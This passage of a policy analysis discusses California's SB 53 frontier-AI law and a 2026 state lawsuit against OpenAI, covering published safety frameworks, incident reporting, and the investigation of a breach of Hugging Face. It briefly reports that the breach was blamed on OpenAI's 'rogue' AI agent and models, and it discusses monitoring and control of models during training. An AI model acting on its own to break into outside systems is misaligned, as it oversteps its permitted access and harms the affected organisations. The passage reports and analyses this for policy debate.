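California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November. His office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that the suit blames the Hugging Face breach on the lack of safeguards. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the company is also accused of making deceptive safety claims and creating a public nuisance.

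Lawsuits for deception and public nuisance long predate SB 53 and do not depend on its definition of a critical safety incident. SB 53 expressly preserves rights and remedies under other laws, so the state could sue over an event that its own emergency office thought OpenAI did not have to report.

### Is publication enough?

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said SB 53 sets a low minimum standard because a company only has to adopt a plan of its choice, describe it honestly and follow it. The company can also change the plan. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute warned that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger levels. SB 53 allows material changes of this kind as long as the company publishes and justifies them.

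The law may also discourage precise promises, because the Attorney General can more easily enforce a commitment to stop at a particular test score than a commitment to "appropriate safeguards". OpenAI's framework makes a fairly strong promise to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the "Critical" level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. After the Hugging Face breach, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) reported that several experts thought the company's models had reached that level. But part of the definition of "Critical" refers to unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and Johnston acknowledged that the flaws in this attack might not meet that requirement.

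California now requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish under SB 53, though developers still largely choose what to promise in them. Nolan's article calls the framework a voluntary commitment, which was true only before 2026.

Supporters of transparency rules can cite these same disputes. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its framework only because both the framework and the system card were public. Published plans also help people who sue under other laws. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), the California Supreme Court allowed an organization's own safety rules as evidence of what due care required. A victim's lawyer could use a frontier AI framework the same way and compare it with other developers' frameworks. This gives companies another reason to promise little, but a plan much weaker than other developers' would also look bad in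 court.

Disclosure can also lead to stronger laws. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to require stricter cybersecurity and monitoring of models during training and evaluation. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, as warning that such rules could become a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors. Kimura added that the protections might be necessary anyway. The revenue threshold would limit the disadvantage to smaller competitors as long as the new duties applied only to large developers.

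The evidence argument is weaker for incidents than for frameworks. Most of what the public knows about the Hugging Face breach came from voluntary disclosures. METR and Redwood could investigate only because OpenAI gave them access. They agreed to limit their investigation to 18 days of activity and not to examine how effective the company's safeguards had been. An annual audit under SB 1047 might have examined those safeguards but would not necessarily have investigated this incident.

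Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the Department of Technology's annual review covers only who has to comply, not the definition of a critical safety incident. Changing that definition would take a new bill. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly summaries of the incidents it has reviewed, with the companies' names removed. If developers share the office's view of the Hugging Face breach, the first summary may contain very little.
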